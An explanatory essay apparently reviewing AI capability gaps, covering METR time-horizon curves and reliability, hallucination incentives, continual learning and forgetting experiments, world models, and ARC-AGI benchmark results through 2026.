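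In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned his earlier view that agents fail at a constant rate during a task. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, *k*, that describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A falling failure rate would mean that agents do better than Ord first thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

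The misfit most affects forecasts of high reliability. The next table compares Ord's original curve with two others drawn through both measured horizons of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Curve | 99% horizon | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 4 minutes | 6.1 | 24 months |
| METR's logistic curve | 7 seconds | 11.3 | 45 months |
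| Weibull curve | 2.5 seconds | 12.8 | 51 months |

The figures in seconds are unreliable because they extend a curve far beyond the two points that determine it. Fits to the full results disagree even more. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data don't favour either curve. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that much useful work requires 99% reliability.

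The 80% horizon also depends on how success is defined. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) separates success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a randomly chosen task of that length. The second is lower because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest raise it. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's analysis gave an 80% horizon of 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second. METR's figure was 42 minutes on its newer tasks. Assuming steady exponential growth, switching from the first definition to the second moves the average forecast date for a month-long 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030.

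In the discussion below Moss's post, a statistician who works with METR agreed that the second definition is the right one, but he calculated time horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss's analysis treated errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans as real differences in difficulty.

### Why failures pile up on short tasks

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall as a task goes on, even if the rate is constant within each task. A real fall would be encouraging, because it would mean that agents that get past the start of a task usually finish it. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half a half-life of eight hours. The average success rate is then 80% at 20 minutes and 50% at about 90 minutes, so the 80% horizon is 0.22 of the 50% horizon, instead of the 0.32 that Ord's formula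 gives for a single half-life. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so the tasks on which agents still succeed at longer lengths are mostly easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot rule out a constant failure rate, and uses repeated attempts to test for one. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both involve two hours of risk. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so the test still works when they are mixed. More double successes than two-hour successes would suggest that the failure rate rises with task length, and fewer would suggest that it falls.

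In METR's data, no AI model showed a clearly falling rate. For all five leading models in the older data, pairs of runs started at different times pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, three of five leading models gave the same result, but none of ten did when Zhao used all pairs of runs on only the tasks with measured human times. The analysis also depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, for example that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and programming, and Zhao checked their work.

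The error rate may rise because early mistakes make later ones more likely, or because each minute of work is harder in longer tasks. Researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths to tell these causes apart.

In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, a system's repeated attempts at the same task had the same outcome far more often than they would if its errors were independent. Much of what looks like unreliability therefore seems to come from lacking an ability the task requires, rather than from bad luck, so trying again does little to help.

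### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks allow a rough test outside benchmarks. OpenAI doesn't publish half-lives, so the table gives half-lives calculated from those rates with Ord's original formula. The calculation assumes that tasks in the two- to four-hour group typically take three hours and those in the four- to eight-hour group six. It also assumes that researchers delegated similar tasks in both months, though OpenAI warns that they may not have.

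| Month | Success at about 3 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Success at about 6 hours | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 1.4 hours | 13% | 2.0 hours |
| October 2026 | 46% | 2.7 hours | 35% | 4.0 hours |

In both groups the implied horizon grew about 1.9-fold in seven months, which means it doubled about every seven and a half months. With METR's curve, the same success rates gave a doubling time of about five months, so the estimate again depends on the choice of formula. Both doubling times are longer than the 3.6 months reported for benchmark tasks.

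The formula fits the level of success poorly. With a constant failure rate, success at six hours should be the square of success at three hours, which would have been 21% in October, but it was 35%. The formula also implies an 80% horizon of between 52 and 77 minutes, while Naam's estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes. Agents again do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant failure rate predicts. This pattern would appear if the tasks were a mixture of easy, hard and impossible ones, or if researchers delegated long tasks only when they expected them to go well.

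### Invented facts

Language models also make false statements, often with complete confidence, which is called hallucination. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that training and testing encourage it by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would therefore average 0.2 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would score better.

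On this account, LeCun was wrong that such models cannot be made more factual without a new design, since a change in scoring would help. The change would not add any knowledge, though, and a model that declines to answer more often gives fewer correct answers as well as fewer false ones. The method also requires the model's confidence to roughly match its accuracy, and requires someone to find out which answers were wrong. Both are harder for a claim in the middle of a long research report than for a quiz question.

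### How much reliability is enough

Human-level performance doesn't always require 99% success, because people fail too. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord's 2025 paper gives this figure as 6.25%, but his formula yields 0.4%. People may be better at repairing mistakes, although combining results from people of different ability would also make success fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

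*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses these human results as the standard to find the longest task at which an AI model is still more reliable than people. That length doubled every 1.9 months, which suggested human-level reliability in roughly 2026 or 2027. The 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The standard is lenient because METR's participants resembled new hires with little background, while a professional knows the job and can usually come back the next day to fix a mistake.

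On tasks that a program can score, the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success appears to be growing in line with the trend. The leading 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in February 2025 to about three hours in September 2026, doubling about every five months. Over the same period, the 50% horizon rose from about an hour to a working week, so the ratio between the two widened from 4 to about 13. These figures come from different task sets, but if the widening is real, the delay between reaching a given task length at 50% success and reaching it at 80% is growing, and forecasters can't treat it as fixed.

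There is not enough data to tell whether the gap at 99% reliability can be closed at an affordable cost. On a set of 228 tasks like METR's, a system with a true success rate of 99% would fail about two, and one at 98% about five, a difference that could easily arise by chance. On 5,000 short tasks that professionals almost always complete, the expected failures would be 50 and 100. If successive generations of models kept failing 2% of such tasks while their 50% horizons kept doubling, that would be good evidence of a floor on the error rate, and so of a design barrier. If the failure rate kept halving instead, the remaining question would be how much each halving costs.

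## Learning on the job and understanding the physical world

The two abilities that critics most often say current AI lacks are continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after a system goes into use, and an understanding of how the physical world behaves. A language model in use can't learn from repeated mistakes in the way a professional usually can, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change as it performs tasks.

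### Why the weights stay fixed

A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on something new can damage what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny model has a single weight, w, and predicts w × x. Task A requires w to be 1, and task B requires it to be 3. If the model trains on A and then on B, w ends up at 3 and the model gets A wrong. A real network has billions of weights, and some setting of them may suit both tasks, but training on B alone adjusts them only to reduce errors on B. Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting in toy networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still happens in large language models.

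Developers reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, which is practical when they prepare a new model but harder once millions of people are using the model. They also have other reasons not to update its weights during use. Malicious users could teach a model to be abusive, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi points out that safety tests done before release might not apply to a model that keeps changing. Updating a separate model for each customer would also make it harder to process many customers' requests together, according to the blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning*.

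Chatbots seem to remember users because their software saves notes in a database and puts them back into the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Retrieval similarly searches documents and adds relevant passages to the context. Both methods give the model new information without changing its weights.

### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that the lack of continual learning keeps AI out of most jobs. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. These are short tasks that involve only text, yet he rated the models five out of ten and still hired a person for the transcripts. A person might do no better at first, but would learn what he wants.

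Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then passing written advice to the next student. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the advice became. Models do improve within a session. After Patel rewrote a bad paragraph himself, a model's suggestions for the next one were often good, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries preserved only some of it. A coding agent would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work because its summary left out the reason for the change.

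Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. On Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, he said he expected companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year, but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He expects the effect to be enormous once AI reaches that level, because copies of one model could pool what they learned in different jobs.

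This contradicts premise 5, since a model could get better at every task in a benchmark and still be no better after six months in a job than on its first day. Much of an employee's value plausibly comes from accumulated knowledge of the work. Patel's evidence that models can't accumulate it is weaker, because it comes mainly from one person's experience with the models of early 2025. The argument also holds only if written notes can't serve the same purpose.

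### What notes can replace

*Prosaic Continual Learning* rejects that claim. It proposes that after each task, a model write a few short notes for every later copy to read, along with detailed documentation for copies to look up when they need it. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and a task uses half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. At 100 tokens per task, they take 500 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and condense them.

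The notes would supply knowledge of the specific job, and each new model would bring greater general ability. If releases came every day instead of every few months, the result would be hard to distinguish from continual learning. Such notes have worked poorly so far, which the post attributes to models' difficulty in guessing what a fresh copy will need to know. It suggests using reinforcement learning to train models to write more useful notes, scoring them by how well other copies perform with the notes, but describes this as an untested sketch.

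*Learning on the Job* (2026) provides some evidence that the quality of notes matters. It compared different kinds of memory for Mistral Large, a language model with fixed weights, on a set of 97 tasks.

| Memory available to Mistral Large | Success on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Built from experience | 10.3% |
| Built from instruction | 17.0% |
| Built by Anthropic's Sonnet | 28.9% |

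The same model did far better with a memory that another model had built. If Sonnet's advantage came from writing better notes, this kind of learning should improve as models do, without any change to how they work. But 28.9% is a low success rate, and models that learned through notes could still lose solutions they had found. Mistral Large kept 88% of the solutions it had found with memory from experience, but only 65% of those it had found with memory from instruction.

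*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it adapted the software around a fixed model. The model practised six kinds of simulated household task in sequence, with ten attempts at each. Its average success rose from 47% to 63%, with 10.9% forgetting. When the software more strictly rejected changes that harmed earlier tasks, success was 62% and forgetting fell to 2.6%. New lessons can therefore displace old ones even when the weights are fixed, but the problem is easier to control.

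These experiments cover facts and procedures, which are easy to write down. They don't show whether notes could capture an editor's sense of what an audience will like, which is closer to Patel's example. A better test would put an AI system and a new employee in the same job and compare how much each improves over six months.

### Writing experience into the weights

Other researchers are trying to make models learn by updating their weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and lists what follows from it. A program then trains a copy of the model on that list and asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write the kinds of list that lead to the most correct answers.

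| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own lists, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw text taught the model almost nothing, while training on rewritten versions helped a good deal. The best result was still below 50%, on passages that the model could understand fully when they were in its context window. For a fact that fits in the context window, keeping the text there works much better than this kind of training.

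Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. They selected eight puzzles because the model could solve them with the right training settings. SEAL succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with a success rate of 20% before reinforcement learning.

When SEAL learned one passage after another, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. SEAL was also slow, because scoring each list meant training and testing a copy of the model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. *STABLE* (2025) attributes the forgetting to the lack of any check before SEAL accepts an update, and adds a check that rejects or scales back harmful updates.

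*Nested Learning* (2025), from Google, changes the network instead. It replaces the part of a transformer that stores long-term knowledge with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. If new material overwrites knowledge in a fast block, a slower block may still hold that knowledge and can pass it back. The publication *Transformer* reports that Hope, a model with this design, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But Hope had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests did not show whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made models forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted it would be enough. A follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), tested models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions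 into 77 categories.

Other results from 2026 show that forgetting is still a serious problem. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a model four sets of 500 facts in sequence, and after the last set the model retained 31% of its recall of the first. If each later set erased the same share of what remained, ten later sets would leave about 2%. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), models chose the right tools and settings for 77% to 84% of requests just after learning a group of skills, but ordinary training on the next groups quickly destroyed that performance.

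How much a model forgets depends partly on how later lessons are taught. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models 20 facts one at a time, and they remembered earlier facts much better when the training for later facts used varied examples. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which had small models learn from user feedback, found forgetting when the lessons covered the models' skills unevenly, as experience in a real job usually does.

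### Different kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from researchers mostly at UC Berkeley, compared eight methods, some of which changed the model's weights and some of which changed only its instructions. Most of the tests used the same 8-billion-parameter model. No method did well at everything.

| What changed | Worked best | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation | Rewriting the instructions |
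| Facts in monthly copies of Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
| The link between company filings and share prices, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation | Reinforcement learning and rewriting the instructions |

Self-distillation trains a model on new material while keeping its predictions close to its previous version's. This protects old skills when the subject changes, but it makes outdated facts hard to correct. On the Wikipedia test, the self-distilled model's score on unchanged facts also fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning worked better for changed facts, but share prices were such a noisy signal that it often reinforced wrong answers.

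A fourth test used chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. A growing set of notes raised one model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and training on a stronger model's successful attempts helped a smaller model even more. Every system succeeded rarely or never on ten-step chains.

An employee has to deal with all these kinds of change at once, without being told which is which. An AI system that learned on the job would need to work out whether a surprising result was noise, a lasting change or a reason to learn a new skill. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently, according to the study.

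More scale may not help with forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues in which larger language models forgot more. If that also holds for the largest models, updating a model's weights while it is in use is a design barrier that scale alone won't remove, though better methods have begun to lower it. Learning through notes looks more like an on-trend gap, because better models should write and use notes better. Whether human-level AI needs a new method therefore depends largely on how much of a job a model can learn through notes.

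Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Papers published as late as November still reported serious forgetting, though experiments on small models can't show what a leading company has achieved internally. AISI suggested watching for methods like SEAL to move from laboratory demonstrations to real applications. None of the weight-updating experiments above has done so.

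### How many examples a model needs

Learning on the job also requires learning from limited experience. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much. Later training is just as inefficient. Patel says that teaching a model each professional skill takes hundreds of experts, who write examples and marking schemes, and that the model may attempt a single practice problem hundreds or thousands of times.

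A common reply is that evolution gave people a head start. Patel answers that the human genome is about three gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model in it. Evolution could have stored a better way of learning, as Erdil also argues, but this supports the view that current AI lacks something. Another reply is that people also learn from sight and sound, but Patel points out that people born blind or deaf miss much of this data and are just as intelligent.

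Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, but under the Chinchilla formula this reduction has a limit. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's limited size and its limited data each add about 0.08 to its loss. An infinitely large model would avoid the part due to size, so it could reach the same loss even if its limited data added about 0.16. It would then need about a seventh of the data, or roughly 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, which is still almost 1,000 times what a person gets. Patel puts the possible reduction at a factor of about ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

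A reader of Dwarkesh Podcast objected that loss is an unfair measure, because people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token. The reader suggested comparing how well each learns a new language from limited material, which models can do within their context window. Another reader noted that a small fall in loss might greatly improve models' ability to learn from context. Both objections have force, because Chinchilla's formula describes how efficiently a network learns during training, whereas an employer cares how quickly the finished system learns an unfamiliar job. A model can be extremely inefficient in training and still learn quickly from context.

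Patel accepts that the inefficiency may matter little for common tasks. Nobody would train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a company can train a model this way once and use it in billions of sessions. The inefficiency matters more for unusual problems, because no company can prepare a model for all of them. He thinks software engineering involves many such problems, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

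*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that companies are wasting money teaching models one software package at a time if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The first claim is too strong, because the spending could pay for itself within a year or two even if continual learning arrived soon afterwards. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objects that developers will get more from building on the strengths of current models than from copying human learning. Patel replied that comparing models with human learners is still useful for working out what AGI requires.

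### Scoring the abilities separately

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), a paper led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, tries to measure how far AI systems are from AGI. Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, and Hiscott explain its method and results in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). The paper defines AGI as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a different standard from professional competence at most cognitive work. It scores ten abilities, including reasoning, visual processing and memory, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for long-term memory storage.

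Since each ability is worth ten points, a model with no long-term memory that was perfect at everything else would score only 90%. The equal weights are a choice, and an employer might value memory more or less. Another choice was not to count long contexts as long-term memory, on the grounds that they don't work over weeks or months. *Prosaic Continual Learning* disputes this.

Khoja and Hiscott use three categories to sort the shortfalls by what it would take to remove them. Ordinary engineering means steady improvement with known methods. A standard breakthrough is an advance on the scale of the first reasoning models, and a paradigm shift is one on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They think none of the shortfalls requires a paradigm shift.

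| Ability | Measured performance | What they expect it to take |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning about images | 43.8% for GPT-4o, 70.8% for GPT-5, 88.9% for people | Ordinary engineering |
| Remembering a space while navigating it | 38.8% for GPT-4o, 59.7% for GPT-5, higher for people | Ordinary engineering |
| Judging whether a video is physically possible | Slightly better than chance for the best models | Probably ordinary engineering |
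| Avoiding invented facts | Over 30% of answers wrong for GPT-5, far fewer for Claude models | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory storage | Zero for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | A standard breakthrough |

The first two rows show clear improvement in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. On spatial reasoning, the gap to the human average fell from 45 points to 18. The third row isn't based on a trend. Khoja and Hiscott are optimistic there because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once, which is weaker evidence than a rising score.

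At least one of their expectations has held up. They wrote that models were still below the human level on ARC-AGI, probably because of poor perception rather than poor reasoning, and that ordinary engineering could fix this. Nine months later, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model had scored 97.5% on the original benchmark. There is less evidence of the memory breakthrough they expected, since methods published in 2026 reduce forgetting but don't eliminate it.

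Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Because a model without long-term memory can score at most 90%, this forecast implies at least a 50% chance of a breakthrough in continual learning by the end of 2028. Patel gives even odds for 2032. Part of the difference may come from their different standards, since passing a memory test is easier than learning any white-collar job as smoothly as a person does.

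### LeCun's case for world models

A world model is a system that learns to predict how a situation will unfold, including the effects of its own actions. Yann LeCun, whose prediction about an object on a table failed, argues that AI needs a world model and that scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA.

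A conventional video model learns to predict the pixels of the next frame. If a ball rolls across a carpet, it has to predict every visible fibre as well as the ball. JEPA first compresses the scene into an abstract description, which might include the ball's position and speed but leave out the fibres, and then predicts the next description. A second system would learn from the results of its actions. It could use JEPA's world model to compare possible actions before trying them, and so need less trial and error.

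Some experimental evidence supports this. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. For now, planning with world models works only on fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, aims to extend it, and supporters hope it will also work for abstract goals such as entering a new market. They suspect that language models are unreliable on long tasks because they model cause and effect poorly.

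Progress since 2024 counts against the strongest form of this claim. Language models went from completing software tasks that take minutes to completing ones that take about a working week, and plans for these tasks fail if the model misjudges the effects of its own changes. Language models may still have a poor grasp of cause and effect in offices or kitchens, where mistakes show up more slowly than when a program crashes. To support LeCun's view, a JEPA system would have to beat language models at planning tasks much longer than moving an object.

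IntPhys 2, the Meta benchmark that produced the near-chance 2025 video scores in the table above, tests physical understanding more directly, but models may score low because they fail to see what happens in the videos, not because they lack understanding. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual reasoning, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. Testing models on written descriptions of the IntPhys 2 videos would show whether the problem is perception or understanding.

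Realistic video generation is weak evidence of physical understanding, because a model can learn how things look without learning what makes them move. It is still useful, because good simulations could partly make up for inefficient learning by supplying experience that is easy to generate. Transformer reports that world models already produce photorealistic images and help train self-driving cars, and that Google DeepMind announced plans in 2025 for very large models that simulate the world.

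Driving shows how much experience current methods use. A writer for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles, more than 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. Patel makes the same point about robots. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended tasks.

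Forgetting may be easier to prevent in robots. *CLARE* (2026) adds small modules to a robot's model as it learns new tasks, along with a router that selects the right module for each situation. Because the old modules don't change, the robot kept its earlier skills, and it completed three different tasks in a row without being told which module to use. This works for a handful of separate tasks, but a job in which every skill draws on the others would be harder to divide up.

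Slow progress in robotics need not delay human-level AI as defined here, since most cognitive work doesn't require a robot's hands, but a poor grasp of what is on a screen would. METR found that time horizons are far shorter for visual computer use than for programming. Patel expects computer use to improve slowly because models have no large collection of recorded computer use to learn from, and because a model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices.

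## New problems and original ideas

A system could learn a job thoroughly and still get stuck on a problem that nobody in that job has faced before. Most of the experts AISI interviewed in 2025 considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming of AI systems. Agents built to write scientific papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting hypotheses. Critics often say this is because language models only recombine material from their training data. If so, premise 5 would fail for any work that needs something new.

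The claim is hard to test because people also build new ideas out of old ones. It is easier to test the narrower claim that models succeed only on problems that closely resemble their training data. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a series of tests to check this.

### Skill and the acquisition of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, as distinct from how skilled it is at a task. Measuring it requires accounting for the system's prior knowledge, how much practice it had, and how far the new task differs from anything it had met. If one player reaches a certain standard at an unfamiliar game after ten rounds and another needs ten million, the first has learned more efficiently, though both are now equally skilled.

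Chollet was concerned that developers can increase a system's skill without improving this efficiency. In the 1970s, researchers expected a champion chess program to need planning, learning and other general abilities, because human players use them. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without most of these abilities, and its methods were of little use beyond similar board games.

A program could master a video game by storing a good move for an enormous number of situations and looking up the most similar situation each time. Storing more situations would make it play better, but would not help it play a different game. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked much like this. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play and beat top human players at a restricted version of the game. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat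 it reliably.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Forecasters don't need to settle the definition, because an employer has no reason to care how a system acquired its skill as long as developers could get enough training data for the job. Chollet's distinction between skill and efficient learning matters for the parts of a job where developers can't get enough data.

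His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules use only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and containment, and each puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds.

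### Five years of low scores and a sudden jump

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although pretraining had grown enormously in between. A line through those two scores rises by 1.25 points a year and would have reached 85% after another 64 years. Programs that tried many combinations of hand-written rules scored higher than both language models, reaching about 20% in a 2020 competition.

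By late 2024 the best competition entry had reached 55.5%, partly through test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle's examples before the model answers. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, described the unclaimed grand prize as strong evidence that a solution did not yet exist. In December, the month the report came out, the organisers tested a preview of o3, OpenAI's second major reasoning model, and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

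| Setting | Score on private puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |

Using 172 times as much compute roughly halved o3's errors, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Halving them again at that rate would have cost over $780,000 a puzzle, whereas the organisers had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Extra inference compute alone was therefore not a practical way to solve the remaining puzzles.

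Chollet argued that earlier language models had stored millions of small programs but could only fetch the one that best matched a prompt, not combine them in new ways. He thought o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning until it found a new combination that fitted the puzzle, though he was guessing at its inner workings.

He also argued that no amount of extra compute would have raised GPT-4 to the same scores. Later evidence supports him. Even the pretrained models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without reasoning first, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

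Sceptics of pretraining had therefore found a real design barrier. But anyone who concluded that human-level performance on such puzzles was decades away was badly wrong, because a different kind of training removed the barrier within months of GPT-4o's release. Forecasters who trusted the general trend predicted the outcome correctly, but the driver they had been measuring was not enough to produce it.

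### ARC-AGI-2 and training for the test

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but a puzzle may combine several rules or require applying them in sequence. People take about five minutes per puzzle. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30%. The version OpenAI released that April scored about 3%.

Fifteen months later, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored above 90%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, published in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto describes GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per puzzle as negligible. Scores also rose in the competition for open-source systems that run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score went from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize.

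These scores made at least one theoretical argument out of date. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued in March that neural networks' persistent difficulty with ARC was to be expected because their architecture produces systematic reasoning only with added corrections. Written reasoning could count as such a correction. If so, the argument may still be true of networks without it, but forecasters can no longer use it to predict which puzzles AI will fail.

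A more serious objection is that developers may have trained their models on this type of puzzle. A model can invent and solve new ARC-style puzzles, a program can check the solutions, and the developer can train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would cover the range of likely puzzles so densely that the private test puzzles would hardly be new. The model would then resemble the stored-moves program, except that it would rely on stored ways of reasoning instead of stored moves.

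The foundation believes that something like this happened with both tests, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 used ARC's codes for green (3) and magenta (6), although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained the codes. OpenAI confirmed that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the foundation had no version without that training to compare it with.

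Gemini's use of the codes shows that it had seen ARC material, but not how much that raised its score. Training on similar puzzles was also not enough by itself to score highly in 2025. That year's winning team, from NVIDIA, used synthetic puzzles and test-time training on a small model and scored only 24%. The later gains probably came from both better general reasoning and more practice, but nobody outside the companies can say how much came from each.

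### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changed the format to make such practice less useful. Each environment is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions, not even what counts as winning, and has to find out by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones. The foundation included a game only if at least two of every ten members of the public who tried it finished it. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that an average person would solve them all.

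The score depends on how many actions the player uses:

score on a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure comes from a typical person among those who completed the level. An AI system that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

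| Model | Score | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | by July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | by July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | September 2026 |

To save money, the foundation stops a run once the system has used five times as many actions on a level as people need. A system that barely finished every level within that limit would score about 4%, so harsh scoring alone does not explain the 0.5% in March, when the models finished almost none of the levels. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than people use would score 62.7%.

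Astra's run on the 55 games used for these scores cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. A person earned roughly $18 for each game they finished, according to the foundation's figures.

### What the software around the model contributed

The same model can score very differently depending on its harness, the software that connects it to the game and manages its memory. The scores in the table come from a standard harness that lets each model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, at a cost of $18,817.

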